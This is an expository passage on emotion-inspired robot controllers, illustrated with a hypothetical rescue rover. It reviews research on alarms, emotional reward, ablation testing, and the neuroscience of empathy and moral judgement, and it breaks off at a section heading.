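Critics of active inference complain that it can fit almost any behaviour after the fact. A modeller can say that an animal explored because it was reducing uncertainty, or hid because it was predicting safety. The range of applications adds to the suspicion. *Feeling our place in the world* extends the idea of valence as model fitness to self-esteem, and *Consciousness in active inference* uses confidence in the action model to explain subjectivity.

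The rover took the usual route 88% of the time with β = 4 and a difference in value of 0.5. It would do exactly the same with β = 2 and a difference of 1, because only the product of the two numbers affects its choices. An observer who saw only the choices couldn't tell whether the rover was confident or cared more about the outcome. Albarracin and colleagues found in their simulations that when they multiplied the weights on both players' outcomes by a constant, the agents behaved identically to ones with correspondingly higher confidence.

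Defenders of free energy minimisation can fairly reply that it is a general framework, like probability theory, and that only particular models built with it need to be testable. Hesp and colleagues' model restricts what can happen by specifying how confidence should change from one trial to the next. But to test it, a researcher would have to fix the agent's preferences before seeing any behaviour, and then separate confidence from reward. For example, the rover could search one building with few survivors, all where its plans predict, and another with many survivors in unexpected places. If confidence in its plans drives the rover's affect, it should stick to them more firmly in the first building. A rover whose confidence followed its average reward would stick to its plans more firmly in the second.

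## Assembling the controller and testing whether emotion helps

The rover now has four mechanisms that can change what it does next. Its needs make charging and cooling down rewarding, its fear circuit predicts harm, its alarm changes many settings together, and its bodily markers rule out routes. A builder can test each one alone, but they can conflict in a shared controller. If the rover hears a hiss when its battery is low, one mechanism may make it retreat while another sends it to the charger, so the builder has to decide which mechanisms can interrupt others.

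### Interrupts, alarms and modes

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, proposed in 1967 that emotions interrupt ongoing behaviour. A mind that has several goals but works on one at a time needs a way to drop its current task when something more urgent happens. *Learning Behavior-Selection by Emotions and Cognition in a Multi-Goal Robot Task* (Gadanho, 2003) gives three reasons for a robot to drop a behaviour: it has reached its goal, circumstances have made the behaviour inappropriate, or the behaviour isn't going to succeed. The timing matters because the robot will get nothing done if it switches too early and may drive into the steam if it switches too late.

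An interrupt stops only the current activity, so the philosopher Aaron Sloman added an alarm system that also redirects everything else. As Arbib and Fellous describe it, Sloman's design has a reactive level that produces immediate actions, a deliberative level that compares possible plans, and a "meta-management" level that monitors and adjusts internal processes. The alarm exchanges signals with every component. In the rover, the fear circuit is reactive, the route planner is deliberative, and a program that detects a lack of progress is part of meta-management. The broadcast alarm variable serves as Sloman's alarm.

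The controller also has to choose what the robot does after an alarm. Arbib proposes that a robot first choose a mode, which is a group of related strategies such as fleeing, and then choose a strategy within it. If the rover has four modes with 30 strategies each, choosing the mode first means comparing 4 + 30 = 34 options instead of 120. The idea draws on S-RETIC, a 1969 model of the reticular formation, a network in the core of the brainstem. Each module in the model received slightly different inputs and estimated which mode the animal should be in. The modules exchanged estimates until they converged on one mode, and the whole animal then switched to it.

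Arbib and Fellous point out that committing quickly to one mode can rule out the best strategy, occasionally with disastrous results. The robot can also fail in the opposite way, acting too late because something like worry favours further analysis for too long.

Juan Velásquez's Cathexis was one of the earliest architectures to include emotions. According to *Emotion in Reinforcement Learning Agents and Robots*, Cathexis gave the pet robot Yuppy psychologist Paul Ekman's six basic emotions (anger, fear, joy, sadness, surprise and disgust), and later formed the basis for Kismet. Gadanho notes that in designs of this kind, drives trigger behaviours that the designer wrote to correct each deviation. This makes the robot predictable, since a low battery always sends it to the charger, but it can't discover a better response for itself.

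### One minute inside the rover

In the assembled rover, the mechanisms work in a fixed order:

1. Safety cut-offs, such as the one that stops the motor at 96 °C, act directly and nothing can overrule them.
2. The fear circuit sets the alarm, which rises at once and then decays with a time constant of 50 seconds.
3. The alarm and the needs give each mode a score, and the highest score wins. The active mode gets a bonus of 0.1 to prevent flickering.
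4. The markers discard bad routes within the winning mode, and the planner works out the details.

In this example, which uses invented numbers, retreating scores the same as the alarm, searching always scores 0.45, and going to a person scores 0.80. Charging scores the battery's set point of 0.8 minus its current charge, but only once the charge has fallen to 0.3. The rover starts the minute with a charge of 0.302 and uses 0.008 a minute. The scores below include the bonus.

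| Time | Event | Retreat | Charge | Search | Person | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Nothing unusual | 0 | 0 | 0.55 | 0 | Search |
| 10 s | Hiss | 0.66 | 0 | 0.55 | 0 | Retreat |
| 15 s | Charge falls to 0.3 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0 | Retreat |
| 30 s | Camera shows no steam | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0 | Charge |
| 45 s | Rover detects a person | 0 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.80 | Person |

The hiss produces an alarm of 0.655, the fear circuit's output after its second run of steam bursts. The alarm widens the camera's sweep from 60 to 139 degrees and lowers the speed limit to 48% of normal. The lower speed limit is a mistake that a test of the alarm alone could easily miss. Driving slowly makes sense near loose masonry, but not when the rover is trying to get away from steam. The motor program should ignore the alarm's speed limit in retreat mode.

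The rover can retreat by the stairwell, the corridor or the duct. With a charge of 0.3 and a motor temperature of 0.4, the routes' markers are −0.26, −0.11 and −0.24, so only the corridor stays above the cut-off of −0.2. At a charge of 0.6, the duct's marker was −0.12, so the rover would have kept it as an option. The low battery therefore limits where the rover can retreat, even though the rover hasn't selected charging as its behaviour.

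Five seconds later, charging becomes a candidate but is not selected. The controller must keep it as a candidate so that it can be selected when the camera shows no steam and the alarm is cleared. The fear circuit also learns from the false alarm, so its response to the next hiss will be 0.39. That is too low to stop a search, but it would still slow the rover to 69% of its normal speed.

When the rover detects a person, it immediately reports this by radio, because a report doesn't need the wheels and so doesn't compete with other modes. The planner then checks the battery. The charge is 0.296, which is 0.196 above the limit and enough for about 24 minutes. If the person is three minutes away and the charger is eight minutes from there, the rover can safely go to the person first.

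If the rover had already been on its way to the person when it heard the hiss, the bonus would have raised that mode's score to 0.90, and the rover would not have retreated. It might have driven into the steam until the cut-off stopped its motor. The designers have to decide how much risk the rover should take for a person, rather than leave it to a bonus meant to prevent flickering.

### When a learned model does the planning

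The planner could also be a language model that writes out the steps, or a single neural network that turns camera images directly into movements. If the language model takes three seconds to write a plan, it can't respond to falling masonry in time. The cut-offs, the fear circuit and the alarm therefore have to run outside the model and be able to cancel its plan. The alarm can then request a new plan limited to retreating. The markers can check each plan before the rover acts on it and reject any step predicted to drain the battery or strain the motor too much.

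If a single network controls both vision and action, there are no separate camera and motor programs for the alarm to adjust. The designer can add the alarm as an extra input, but must do so during training so that the network learns to use it. The designer can also leave the network unchanged and limit its speed commands, or switch to a second network trained to retreat. Switching is easier to evaluate because the main network is the same with and without the alarm.

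There is little evidence yet that any of this helps. In their 2025 survey, Li and colleagues describe a system that retrieves stored memories for a language model by emotional similarity as well as meaning. This raised the model's accuracy on a benchmark of personality types from 37.5% to 50%, but the benchmark involved no robot. They also describe NEMO, a planning framework with an "emotion selector" that reorders subtasks, and a robot path planner by Sidler and colleagues in which emotion significantly changed speed and completion time, though such a change isn't necessarily an improvement. The survey includes no test of whether adding needs or an alarm to a robot with a language-model planner or a vision-and-action network helps it do its job better.

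### Emotion as a reward and as a trigger

Gadanho and Hallam ran some of the earliest experiments on whether emotion helps a robot learn. Their robot derived happiness, sadness, fear and anger from internal quantities such as hunger, pain and temperature. Their results in *Exploring the Role of Emotions in Autonomous Robot Learning* (1998) suggested that emotions could divide a task into smaller problems by focusing the robot's attention on what was relevant at the time.

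Emotion worked less well as a reward. In a simulated survival task with obstacles and energy sources, emotional reward was unsuitable when the program chose between primitive actions, because emotions lasted longer than actions. If the rover bumps into a wall and stays afraid for ten seconds, but chooses a new action every tenth of a second, the next 100 actions are all punished, including the correct one of backing away. When the program chose between whole behaviours, such as following a wall, emotional reward did about as well as a standard reward function, but no better.

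Emotion was more promising as a trigger for the robot to reconsider what it was doing. Gadanho and Hallam (1999), in *Emotion-triggered Learning in Autonomous Robot Control*, compared this with more traditional ways of detecting relevant events and found that it made learning more efficient. In simulation, it also worked better than reconsidering at the best fixed interval and required much less computation. In the minute traced above, the rover would reconsider four times, once for each event, compared with 60 times if it reconsidered every second.

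Gadanho's 2003 design keeps the trigger but replaces the explicit emotions with a set of needs. Each need can be in a target, recovery or danger state. It leaves the target state when its value becomes deficient and returns only when the value is optimal again, which helps prevent dithering. The reward at each step is the robot's "well-being":

well-being = 0.6 × state + changes + 0.2 × predictions

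- The state term is 1 if every need is in its target state or improving. Otherwise it is minus the largest deviation among the needs that are neither.
- The changes term is +1 when a need returns to its target state, −0.4 when it moves from target to recovery, −1 when it enters danger and +0.4 when it moves from danger to recovery.
- The predictions term rewards cues that a need is about to improve and penalises cues that it is about to get worse.

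Each need also has a weight, which is 1 in this example. Suppose the rover's battery becomes deficient at a deviation of 0.5. The rover's well-being at that step is 0.6 × (−0.5) − 0.4 = −0.7. Well-being rises to 0.6 once the rover starts charging, and it reaches 1.6 at the step when the battery returns to its target state. Changes and predictions guide learning and also trigger a new choice of behaviour.

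With these numbers, the rover can sometimes gain by leaving the target state and returning to it. Leaving subtracts 0.4 and returning adds 1, so a round trip adds 0.6. The state term normally cancels this gain, but it depends only on the worst need. If the motor is stuck at a deviation of 0.6, a battery deviation of 0.5 doesn't affect the state term, so the rover gains by draining and recharging its battery. A builder who copies the formula can fix this by making the penalty for leaving equal to the bonus for returning.

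Gadanho reports that this design performed about as well as the earlier one with explicit emotions. This suggests that the needs and the trigger were the useful parts, and that the robot didn't need separate states called happiness or fear. Gadanho also added a second learner that collected explicit rules, because the neural networks tended to average opposite outcomes in similar situations into neutral ones. She found that both learners improved performance, though this test also used a simulated robot.

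### What 52 papers established

Thomas Moerland, Joost Broekens and Catholijn Jonker reviewed 52 papers for *Emotion in Reinforcement Learning Agents and Robots*. Overall, the papers reported that emotion helped. Some emotional agents earned more reward or learned faster, while others had fewer collisions or switched between goals at better times. Many of the papers on learning performance included a non-emotional agent for comparison.

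Together, these results are less convincing than they look. Most of the agents were simulated, and most had only a small number of possible situations to learn about. Research teams usually designed their own tests, and the survey found no case in which another team had reproduced an emotional scenario. A team that designs both the robot and its world can easily choose a world in which its mechanism is useful, without meaning to. Moerland and colleagues often couldn't tell from a paper exactly how its system worked, which makes it hard for others to check the result.

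They recommend that researchers decide what they are claiming before they choose a test. A claim about learning needs a baseline without emotion. If researchers claim that the robot's emotions rise and fall as an animal's do, they need to compare those emotions with a psychological theory or, better, with data. A claim about people's reactions usually needs a questionnaire, with all the answers reported. Some of the papers reported results for only some of their questions, which makes it more likely that a few striking results arose by chance.

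### A fair test for the rover

The team should choose its measures before the first run. For the rover, these could be the number of people found, the damage to the rover and the time spent stuck. Counting how often the rover "showed fear" would only measure whether the mechanism switched on.

Ablation means removing one component and measuring what gets worse. The rover has four main mechanisms, so the team needs to test the complete version and four versions that each lack one mechanism. It should also remove some pairs, because one mechanism can compensate for the loss of another. Suppose the complete rover succeeds in 80% of runs, removing either the fear circuit or the markers lowers this to 78%, and removing both lowers it to 60%. If the team removed only one mechanism at a time, both would look almost useless.

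Switching a mechanism off can also change something unrelated to emotion. If the alarm averages 0.25, it lowers the average speed limit to 80% of normal, and a rover without it may crash more often just because it drives faster. A better comparison would be to hold the alarm at 0.25 throughout, or to replay an alarm recorded in a different run, which rises and falls just as much but at the wrong times. If the rover does equally well with the replayed alarm, the alarm's timing isn't helping.

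The baseline should be the best non-emotional controller the team can build, such as a scheduler with the same sensors, cut-offs and stored patterns of settings. It needs as much tuning as the emotional version. Suppose the team tries 50 settings of the emotional controller in 100 runs each, and every setting has a true success rate of 80%. The best of them will typically score 88% or 89% by luck. An equally good scheduler tried at only one setting will typically look about eight points worse. The team should try the same number of settings for each controller, then compare the best of each in fresh runs.

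Those fresh runs should take place in buildings that neither controller has encountered, because the best setting for an alarm could easily depend on the surroundings, as the best level of simulated pleasure did for the Nao robot. The team needs about 290 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 70% and 80%. Running them all in one building would mostly show how the rover copes with that building.

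Comparison with animal data tests how well the mechanism models an animal, which is separate from how well it controls a rover, since a mechanism can do one well and the other badly. The comparison should use a result that a rival model could fail to reproduce. Morén and Balkenius's circuit reproduces blocking, but so does the Rescorla–Wagner model, which has no amygdala. The speed of relearning after extinction is a better test because the two models predict different speeds. The researchers should fit the learning rates to data from one group of animals and then predict the results for another.

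### Better liked, but slower

People's opinion of a robot can differ from how well it performs, as Hamacher, Bianchi-Berthouze and colleagues (2016), in *Believing in BERT*, found. Li and colleagues describe the experiment as an assembly task, but the participants were actually making an omelette, with polystyrene eggs. A humanoid robot called BERT2 handed them the ingredients in three versions:

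- BERT A was silent and made no mistakes.
- BERT B was silent, dropped an egg and tried again with a different grip.
- BERT C also dropped an egg and tried again, but it talked, looked regretful and apologised.

Of the 21 participants whose data counted, 15 said they would give BERT C the job, six chose BERT A, and none chose BERT B. Participants were significantly more satisfied with BERT C, although it took 50% longer than the silent versions. The preference for BERT C over BERT A is somewhat uncertain, since a split at least as uneven as 15 to 6 would occur about 8% of the time if people liked the two equally. Two of those who chose BERT C said they would reconsider if the task were for work.

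People may have preferred BERT C more for its communication than for its emotion. It asked whether they were ready for each egg, and one participant said that its speech stopped them wondering what would happen next. A fourth version that gave the same information in a neutral voice, with no apology or regretful face, would have separated the effects of communication and emotion. Much of BERT C's extra time came from waiting for an answer and repeating its question if the answer was no.

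All three versions followed a program written in advance, so the experiment tested the expression of emotion and not its use in organising behaviour. It also shows a weakness of questionnaires, since Hamacher and colleagues suggest that people may even lie to avoid hurting a human-like robot's feelings. A rescue team's opinion of the rover is worth recording, but it shouldn't replace the number of people found as a measure of its performance.

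### A robot that can't stop

Some failures show up only when a robot keeps doing something sensible for too long. A rover could accidentally develop something similar to the obsessive–compulsive behaviour that Matthew Lewis, Naomi Fineberg and Cañamero deliberately built a robot to model. They drew on how psychiatric researchers design animal models.

Suppose the builder adds a need for a clean camera lens, with a set point of 1, and the rover wipes the lens whenever this need scores highest. A stone scratches the lens, and the reading stays at 0.4 however often the rover wipes it. Wiping scores 0.6, or 0.7 with the bonus, which is higher than the score for searching. The rover won't choose charging until its score exceeds 0.7, and by then the charge is below its limit of 0.1. Unless the rover detects a person or something alarms it, it wipes the lens until its battery runs out.

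Each part works as intended. The sensor correctly reports a poor image, wiping usually helps, and the bonus prevents flickering. The problem is that the score measures how bad the lens is, not whether wiping improves it. A program trained on the homeostatic reward could learn to stop wiping a scratched lens because it earns nothing by doing so, but a controller that chooses modes by urgency alone doesn't use that information.

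The rover can solve this by checking its progress, as Belkaid and colleagues' camera robot did. If each wipe that changes nothing multiplies the lens need's score by 0.8, wiping scores 0.41 after three such wipes, including the bonus, and the rover goes back to searching. It should also report the scratch, since lowering the score doesn't repair the lens. The Lego robot that pushed a wall until it died had a related problem because it ignored its bumper. A mechanism that makes a robot persist should therefore leave at least one signal that can make it stop.

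Builders can look for such loops before the robot leaves the laboratory by making each need in turn impossible to satisfy. They can block the charger, jam a temperature reading or lock the last unsearched room. To pass, the rover should give up after a few attempts, report the problem and carry on with whatever it can still do.

### Does it deserve to be called an amygdala?

Cañamero asks what justifies giving software a name like "amygdala." Such names can help researchers think of experiments, such as removing the orbitofrontal component to see whether the robot can still lose a fear. But they can also make ordinary engineering look like a discovery about the brain.

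The same problem affects the names of emotions. The survey by Moerland and colleagues lists a 2012 system by von Haugwitz and colleagues in which the learning rate is 1 minus surprise and the randomness of choices equals anger. A surprised agent therefore learns more slowly, although we would normally expect surprise to speed up learning. The formulas may still suit the task, but the name "surprise" is misleading.

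Adolphs argues that we should attribute emotions to a robot only if it behaves the right way and its internal workings meet criteria drawn from a theory of emotion. Cañamero agrees that criteria are useful but warns against the circular argument of defining emotion by a few properties and then declaring that any machine with those properties has emotions. She suggests drawing the criteria from several disciplines.

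It is reasonable to require a component that models a brain region to match the region in ways the programmer didn't specify directly. It should have similar inputs and outputs, learn similarly, and cause similar failures when damaged. Morén and Balkenius's model meets this requirement fairly well, because disconnecting its orbitofrontal part leaves it unable to unlearn a fear. Liu and Chen's EmoNet meets it less well, because its designers specified the response it had to learn.

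Even Morén and Balkenius's model covers only a small part of what the amygdala does, so "model of fear learning in the amygdala" describes it more accurately than "artificial amygdala". In the rover's code, "threat learner" would be an even better name, because the next engineer will understand what the component does, and the name will still be accurate if neuroscientists change their minds about the amygdala.

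## What brain evidence says about emotion and moral behaviour

Every emotion the rover has so far serves the rover or its search. Some researchers hope that others, such as guilt or concern, could make a robot treat people well. This assumes that human morality depends on emotion, which could mean any of three things:

- Learning: people need emotion to come to accept that hurting others is wrong.
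- Judging: people who have learned this still need emotion to reach normal verdicts on particular cases.
- Acting: people who judge correctly still need emotion to behave accordingly.

A robot could take its moral rules from people who have already learned them if only learning depends on emotion. But if acting on the rules depends on emotion, correct rules aren't enough, and something else in the robot has to make it follow them.

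### Greene's brain scans and their critics

Much of the research uses two versions of a story in which a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In the first, a bystander can flip a switch that diverts the trolley towards one person. In the second, the only way to stop it is to push a heavy man off a footbridge into its path. Both actions kill one person to save five, but most people find flipping the switch more acceptable than pushing the man.

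In 2001, Joshua Greene and colleagues scanned two groups of nine people while they considered dilemmas like these. "Personal" dilemmas such as the footbridge produced more activity in brain areas associated with emotion, and "impersonal" ones such as the switch produced more in areas associated with working memory. People who approved of a personal harm also took longer to answer, as if they had to overcome a first reaction. Greene concluded that a quick emotional response makes people reject the push, while slower reasoning favours saving more people.

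In 2009, Jonathan McGuire and colleagues reanalysed the timing evidence and found that the difference came from a few dilemmas in which almost everyone quickly rejected the harmful option. The difference disappeared when those dilemmas were excluded. Greene accepted this but pointed to other evidence for his theory. In 2012, Guy Kahane and colleagues scanned people considering dilemmas, including some in which the intuitive answer had the best consequences. Brain activity depended more on whether an answer was intuitive than on whether it maximised welfare.

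A more basic limitation of scans is that activity in an emotional area could be a result of the judgement rather than its cause. Rueda (2021) also points out in *Socrates in the fMRI Scanner* that hypothetical dilemmas in a scanner are a poor guide to everyday morality.

### Patients who approve of the push

Brain damage gives better evidence about causes. *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements* (Koenigs, Young and colleagues, 2007) compared six adults who had damage to both sides of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex with 12 patients who had damage elsewhere in the brain and 12 healthy people. The six had mostly intact general intelligence but weak sweating responses to emotional pictures. Interviews and reports from relatives suggested that five of them had a severe loss of empathy, embarrassment and guilt, and that the sixth had a milder loss.

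Everyone answered questions about 50 scenarios: 18 non-moral, 11 impersonal and 21 personal. The groups didn't differ on the non-moral or impersonal ones. They also agreed on eight of the personal ones, such as abandoning a baby to avoid the burden of caring for it, which the patients unanimously rejected. They differed on the other 13, such as smothering a baby to save a group of people, where the patients' odds of approving the harm were 4.7 times those of the healthy group. If healthy people approved 30% of the time, the patients would approve about 67% of the time.

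Koenigs and colleagues suggest that the patients still knew the rules against harming people and in favour of saving them, but lacked the aversion that would normally hold them back when the rules conflicted. Skin conductance results fit this explanation. *Practical Implications of Empirically Studying Moral Decision-Making* reports that healthy people who sweat more over such dilemmas are less likely to endorse the harm, and that patients with ventromedial damage don't show this response before endorsing it. In *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making*, McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues (2016) found that patients with damage to the hippocampus, by contrast, were more aroused than healthy people and rejected more of the sacrifices.

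Still, six patients is a very small sample, and the comparison with healthy people only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.05). "Blunted emotion" is also too simple a description. *The role of social cognition in decision making* notes that such patients are unusually likely to reject unfair offers of money, apparently because they react too strongly. Koenigs and colleagues reply that the damage dulls concern for others but leaves people short-tempered when provoked.

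The patients may also neglect intentions when they judge actions. *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex*, a review of brain-damage studies, reports that they tend to judge by outcomes instead. This affects their verdicts on cases with no conflict between rules, including the attempted murders in *Prefrontal Damage Impairs Judgment of Intent* (2010). Someone who attends mainly to outcomes will also tend to favour sacrificing one person for five, so the dilemmas alone can't show that a lack of emotion explains the patients' choices.

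### Damage before the rules are learned

People who suffer damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex as adults grew up with intact brains. In *Arrested development*, Taber-Thomas, Asp and colleagues (2014) studied people who were injured at 16 or younger. According to the university's own account, *UI study suggests that the ventromedial prefrontal cortex is critical for moral competency* (University of Iowa, 2014), this early-injury group approved of significantly more selfish actions than any other group. One member, injured in early childhood, thought it would be fine to lie on a CV or harm an annoying boss. People injured before the age of five approved of such actions most often, followed by those injured during their school years. Those injured as adults rarely approved of them, much like healthy people.

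The early-injury group usually approved of lying to protect others from physical harm, so they seemed to value other people's welfare, but they apparently gave it too little weight when it conflicted with their own interests.

Researchers at Iowa had earlier described two such people in detail. A vehicle ran over one when she was 15 months old, and surgeons removed a frontal tumour from the other at three months. Both grew up in stable homes with well-adjusted siblings and had normal intelligence, but as young adults they stole, lied, assaulted people and showed no remorse. They reasoned about moral dilemmas mainly in terms of avoiding punishment, as a ten-year-old might. Patients injured as adults can usually still explain the rules, and few of them steal or become violent.

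The likely explanation involves the same sort of learning that the rover's fear circuit does. A child who grabs a toy sees another child cry and is scolded, and taking toys gradually comes to feel bad. If the damage prevents this learning, a child can hear the rule many times without coming to care about it. The woman injured at 15 months was already largely unresponsive to punishment by age three.

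Another possible explanation is that an early injury disrupts much more than emotional learning. *Behavioral effects of congenital ventromedial prefrontal cortex malformation* suggests that distant brain areas may need a working ventromedial cortex to develop normally. Early injuries of this kind are also rare, so the pattern by age is based on few cases.

### Offenders who know right from wrong

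Psychopathy is a personality disorder marked by callousness, lack of guilt and antisocial behaviour. If moral judgement depended on normal emotion, people with psychopathy should judge badly. Early evidence suggested that they do, because psychopathic offenders tended to treat wearing pyjamas to a restaurant and hitting the waiter as equally forbidden. But offenders want to look reformed, which gives them a reason to condemn everything. Eyal Aharoni and colleagues (2012) reduced that incentive by telling offenders how many of the listed acts were wrong even without a rule against them. Offenders with higher overall psychopathy scores then did no worse at identifying those acts.

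Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser (2010), in *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care*, gave 21 of Greene's dilemmas to 14 psychopathic offenders, 23 other offenders and 35 healthy men. All three groups approved of impersonal harms more often than personal ones, and their answers didn't differ significantly. During a stressful test, levels of the stress hormone cortisol rose significantly in the other two groups but not in the psychopathic offenders. The psychopathic offenders therefore gave normal answers to the dilemmas despite having an abnormal emotional response to stress.

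However, the study included 14 psychopathic offenders, so it could reliably detect only a large difference from the healthy men, of about 0.9 standard deviations. On average, the psychopathic group approved of the harm more than the healthy men did on eight of the 11 dilemmas in which it benefited others. Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld (2016), in *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass*, pooled 23 studies with 4,376 participants and found a weak relationship between psychopathy and moral judgment. Psychopathy had a correlation of 0.16 with unusual answers to dilemmas and 0.10 with less mature moral reasoning. These correlations account for about 3% and 1% of the variation between people. Marshall and colleagues counted approval of the push as the unusual answer, although many philosophers would call it correct.

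The wording of the question may also matter. Cima and colleagues, like Koenigs and colleagues, asked "Would you…?", which is about what people would do rather than what is right. *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment* found that psychopathic traits can affect the first without affecting the second. *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* argues that trolley problems test abstract principles, which people can apply without feeling anything, and that psychopathy affects judgements about causing distress. In an online study described in *Beyond Trolleyology*, some participants gave their own view of an action and others gave society's view. Differences in both seemed to contribute to the link between psychopathy and unusual answers.

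Overall, psychopathic people differ only a little from others in how they answer questions about right and wrong, but much more in how they act. An obvious explanation is that they lack concern for others, but psychopathy also involves poor self-control, so some of the harm they do may come from impulsiveness.

### Sharing someone else's pain

Concern for other people might start with sharing their feelings. In 2004, Tania Singer and colleagues scanned 16 women while either they or their partners received painful shocks to the hand. Parts of the insula and the anterior cingulate cortex, a region on the inner surface of the frontal lobes, responded in both cases. Areas that register the location and strength of pain responded mainly to the women's own pain. The women seemed to share the unpleasantness of their partners' pain without the physical sensation.

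But two neighbouring circuits could look like one, as in the scans of basic emotions. Anjali Krishnan and colleagues (2016) compared finer patterns of activity while 28 people felt painful heat or looked at pictures of injuries. They found one pattern for a person's own pain and another for the pictures, and neither responded to the other condition. The insula and the cingulate also respond to many striking events unrelated to pain.

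A drug study provides better evidence of a shared mechanism. Markus Rütgen and colleagues (2015) gave participants a placebo they believed was a painkiller. The placebo reduced both their own pain and their empathy for another person receiving shocks. A drug that blocks the brain's natural opioids prevented both effects. So feeling pain and empathizing with someone else's pain probably share some brain mechanisms, though this doesn't mean that the observer's brain reproduces the other person's pain.

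The neuroscientist James Blair doesn't think emotional empathy is adequately explained by mirror neurons, which respond both when an individual acts and when it sees another do the same. He suggests that a frightened face is just another stimulus that triggers an emotion, like a weapon. On this view, a robot could respond to a trapped person's scream without simulating their pain, as long as it had learned, or been built with, a strong response to screams.

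A shared response also does not determine what the observer will do. Someone upset by a scream can help or walk away until they no longer hear it, and a torturer needs to know what hurts in order to cause pain.

### Rats that spare or free other rats

Some animals appear to respond to another animal's distress. Russell Church reported in 1959 that rats pressed a lever for food less often when each press also shocked a neighbouring rat. They may have been reluctant to cause pain, but fear also makes rats freeze, which would reduce lever pressing too.

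Julen Hernandez-Lallement and colleagues (2020) avoided this problem by giving rats two levers that both delivered food. When a rat's preferred lever began to shock its neighbour, many rats switched to the other. Silencing the anterior cingulate cortex eliminated the effect. The rats also stopped avoiding the harmful lever when it gave three pellets instead of one. A rat might switch to stop its neighbour's unpleasant squeals rather than out of concern for the neighbour, though either motive would be enough to prevent harm.

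Inbal Ben-Ami Bartal, Jean Decety and Peggy Mason (2011) tested whether rats would help another rat trapped in a narrow tube, with a door that only a rat outside could open. Over 12 days, 23 of 30 free rats learned to open the door regularly, compared with five of 40 whose tube was empty or contained a toy. When there was also a tube of chocolate, the free rats typically opened both tubes and left some chocolate for the other rat.

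The free rat may have opened the door only because it wanted company. Bartal's group argued against this because rats kept opening the door even when the trapped rat came out into a separate area. But those rats had already learned that opening the door led to contact. Alan Silberberg and colleagues (2014) found that rats showed little interest in opening the door if contact was impossible from the start.

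A later experiment by Bartal's group is harder to explain by a wish for company alone. Rats given midazolam, a drug that reduces anxiety, mostly stopped freeing trapped rats. They still opened the tube for chocolate, so the drug hadn't made them too sleepy or clumsy to work the door. Some emotional arousal therefore seems to have motivated the helping. It remains unclear whether the helping rat wants to relieve the trapped rat's distress or its own.

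### Is empathy a good guide?

Bartal's rats freed a stranger only if they had lived with a rat of its strain. People have a similar bias. Grit Hein and colleagues (2010) had football fans watch other fans receive painful shocks and let them take half of the pain themselves. Fans helped supporters of their own team more, and a stronger response in the insula to a fellow supporter's pain predicted more help.

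In an experiment by Daniel Batson and colleagues (1995), empathy made people more likely to favour one child unfairly over others. Participants heard about a seriously ill girl on a waiting list for treatment and could move her ahead of children who had been waiting longer or were in greater need. About a third of those asked to stay objective moved her up, compared with nearly three-quarters of those asked to imagine her feelings.

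Decety and Jason Cowell (2014) draw on evidence like this to argue that empathy and morality are separate and can conflict. They also divide empathy into sharing an emotion, caring about the other person's welfare and taking that person's perspective. The psychologist Paul Bloom goes further in *Against Empathy* (2016), comparing empathy to a spotlight that shows one person vividly but leaves out crowds. He wants people to rely instead on reasoning and a more distant compassion. Much ordinary decency does seem possible without shared feeling. Someone can pay taxes honestly or vaccinate a thousand children without feeling what the beneficiaries feel.

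The rover could easily have the spotlight problem. Suppose it calculates its concern for a group by adding up how strongly each person's signals affect it. One person screaming nearby scores 0.9, and three people tapping faintly score 0.2 each, or 0.6 in total, so the rover goes to the one person. If it counted people instead, it would go to the three, provided they were as easy to reach as the one.

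Defenders of emotion reply that moral reasoning has to start from concern for others. Someone may calculate that one route would save three people and another only one, but the result won't motivate them unless they care whether people live. Psychopathy seems to be a real example of such indifference. Bloom largely agrees, since he objects to feeling what others feel but accepts that people need some concern for others to act well. The disagreement is therefore narrower than his title suggests, and the experiments on bias are stronger evidence against using shared distress to set priorities than against concern itself.

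### Why knowing isn't enough

*Human ventromedial prefrontal cortex is necessary for prosocial motivation* (Lockwood, Cutler and colleagues, 2024) is the best direct test of whether people act on their concern for others. It compared 25 patients with ventromedial damage, 15 with damage elsewhere and 40 healthy people. Participants chose between resting and making an effort to earn a reward, which went either to them or to someone else. The patients with ventromedial damage were less willing than the others to work for another person. However, European Scientist's *researchers brain region essential to make us help others* (2024) reports that damage to a nearby subregion made people relatively more willing to help. The ventromedial prefrontal cortex also helps to weigh effort against reward in general, so damage to it may reduce motivation rather than any particular feeling.

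The claim about acting has the best support of the three, especially when doing right takes effort or sacrifice. The evidence includes the patients' reluctance to work for others, the behaviour of the rats on midazolam, and the gap between what psychopathic offenders say and do. The claim about learning is plausible and has the most striking cases, but very few of them. The claim about judging is the weakest, because people with brain damage or psychopathy still reach most of the same verdicts as other people, and emotion seems to matter mainly when two strong moral considerations conflict.

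Even the claim about acting is true only in a moderate form. Patients injured as adults have lost much of their guilt and empathy, yet few turn to theft or violence, so habits formed earlier must account for much of their restraint. People also behave well out of duty, concern for their reputation or fear of punishment.

In the rover's controller, a weight for harm to others could take the place of concern. Suppose a shortcut over a loose slab saves charge worth 0.06 to the rover but has a 30% chance of dropping debris on someone below. The controller multiplies that chance by the weight and subtracts the result from 0.06. With a weight of 0.5, the shortcut is worth 0.06 − 0.15 = −0.09, so the rover goes round. With a weight of 0.1, it is worth 0.06 − 0.03 = 0.03, so the rover drives across. Both rovers estimate the danger equally well, and both could correctly label the shortcut as wrong.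 A fixed rule against crossing when the risk to a person exceeds 10% would stop both rovers without anything resembling an emotion.

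## Building guilt and empathy into a machine

The rover's controller gives harm to others a fixed weight, however much harm the rover does. Human guilt, by contrast, follows a particular wrong and pushes the person to make amends and avoid repeating it. Researchers have built much simpler versions of guilt and empathy into machines, representing guilt as a number that rises after a mistake and empathy as a weight on someone else's outcome.

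### A helicopter that gives up its weapons

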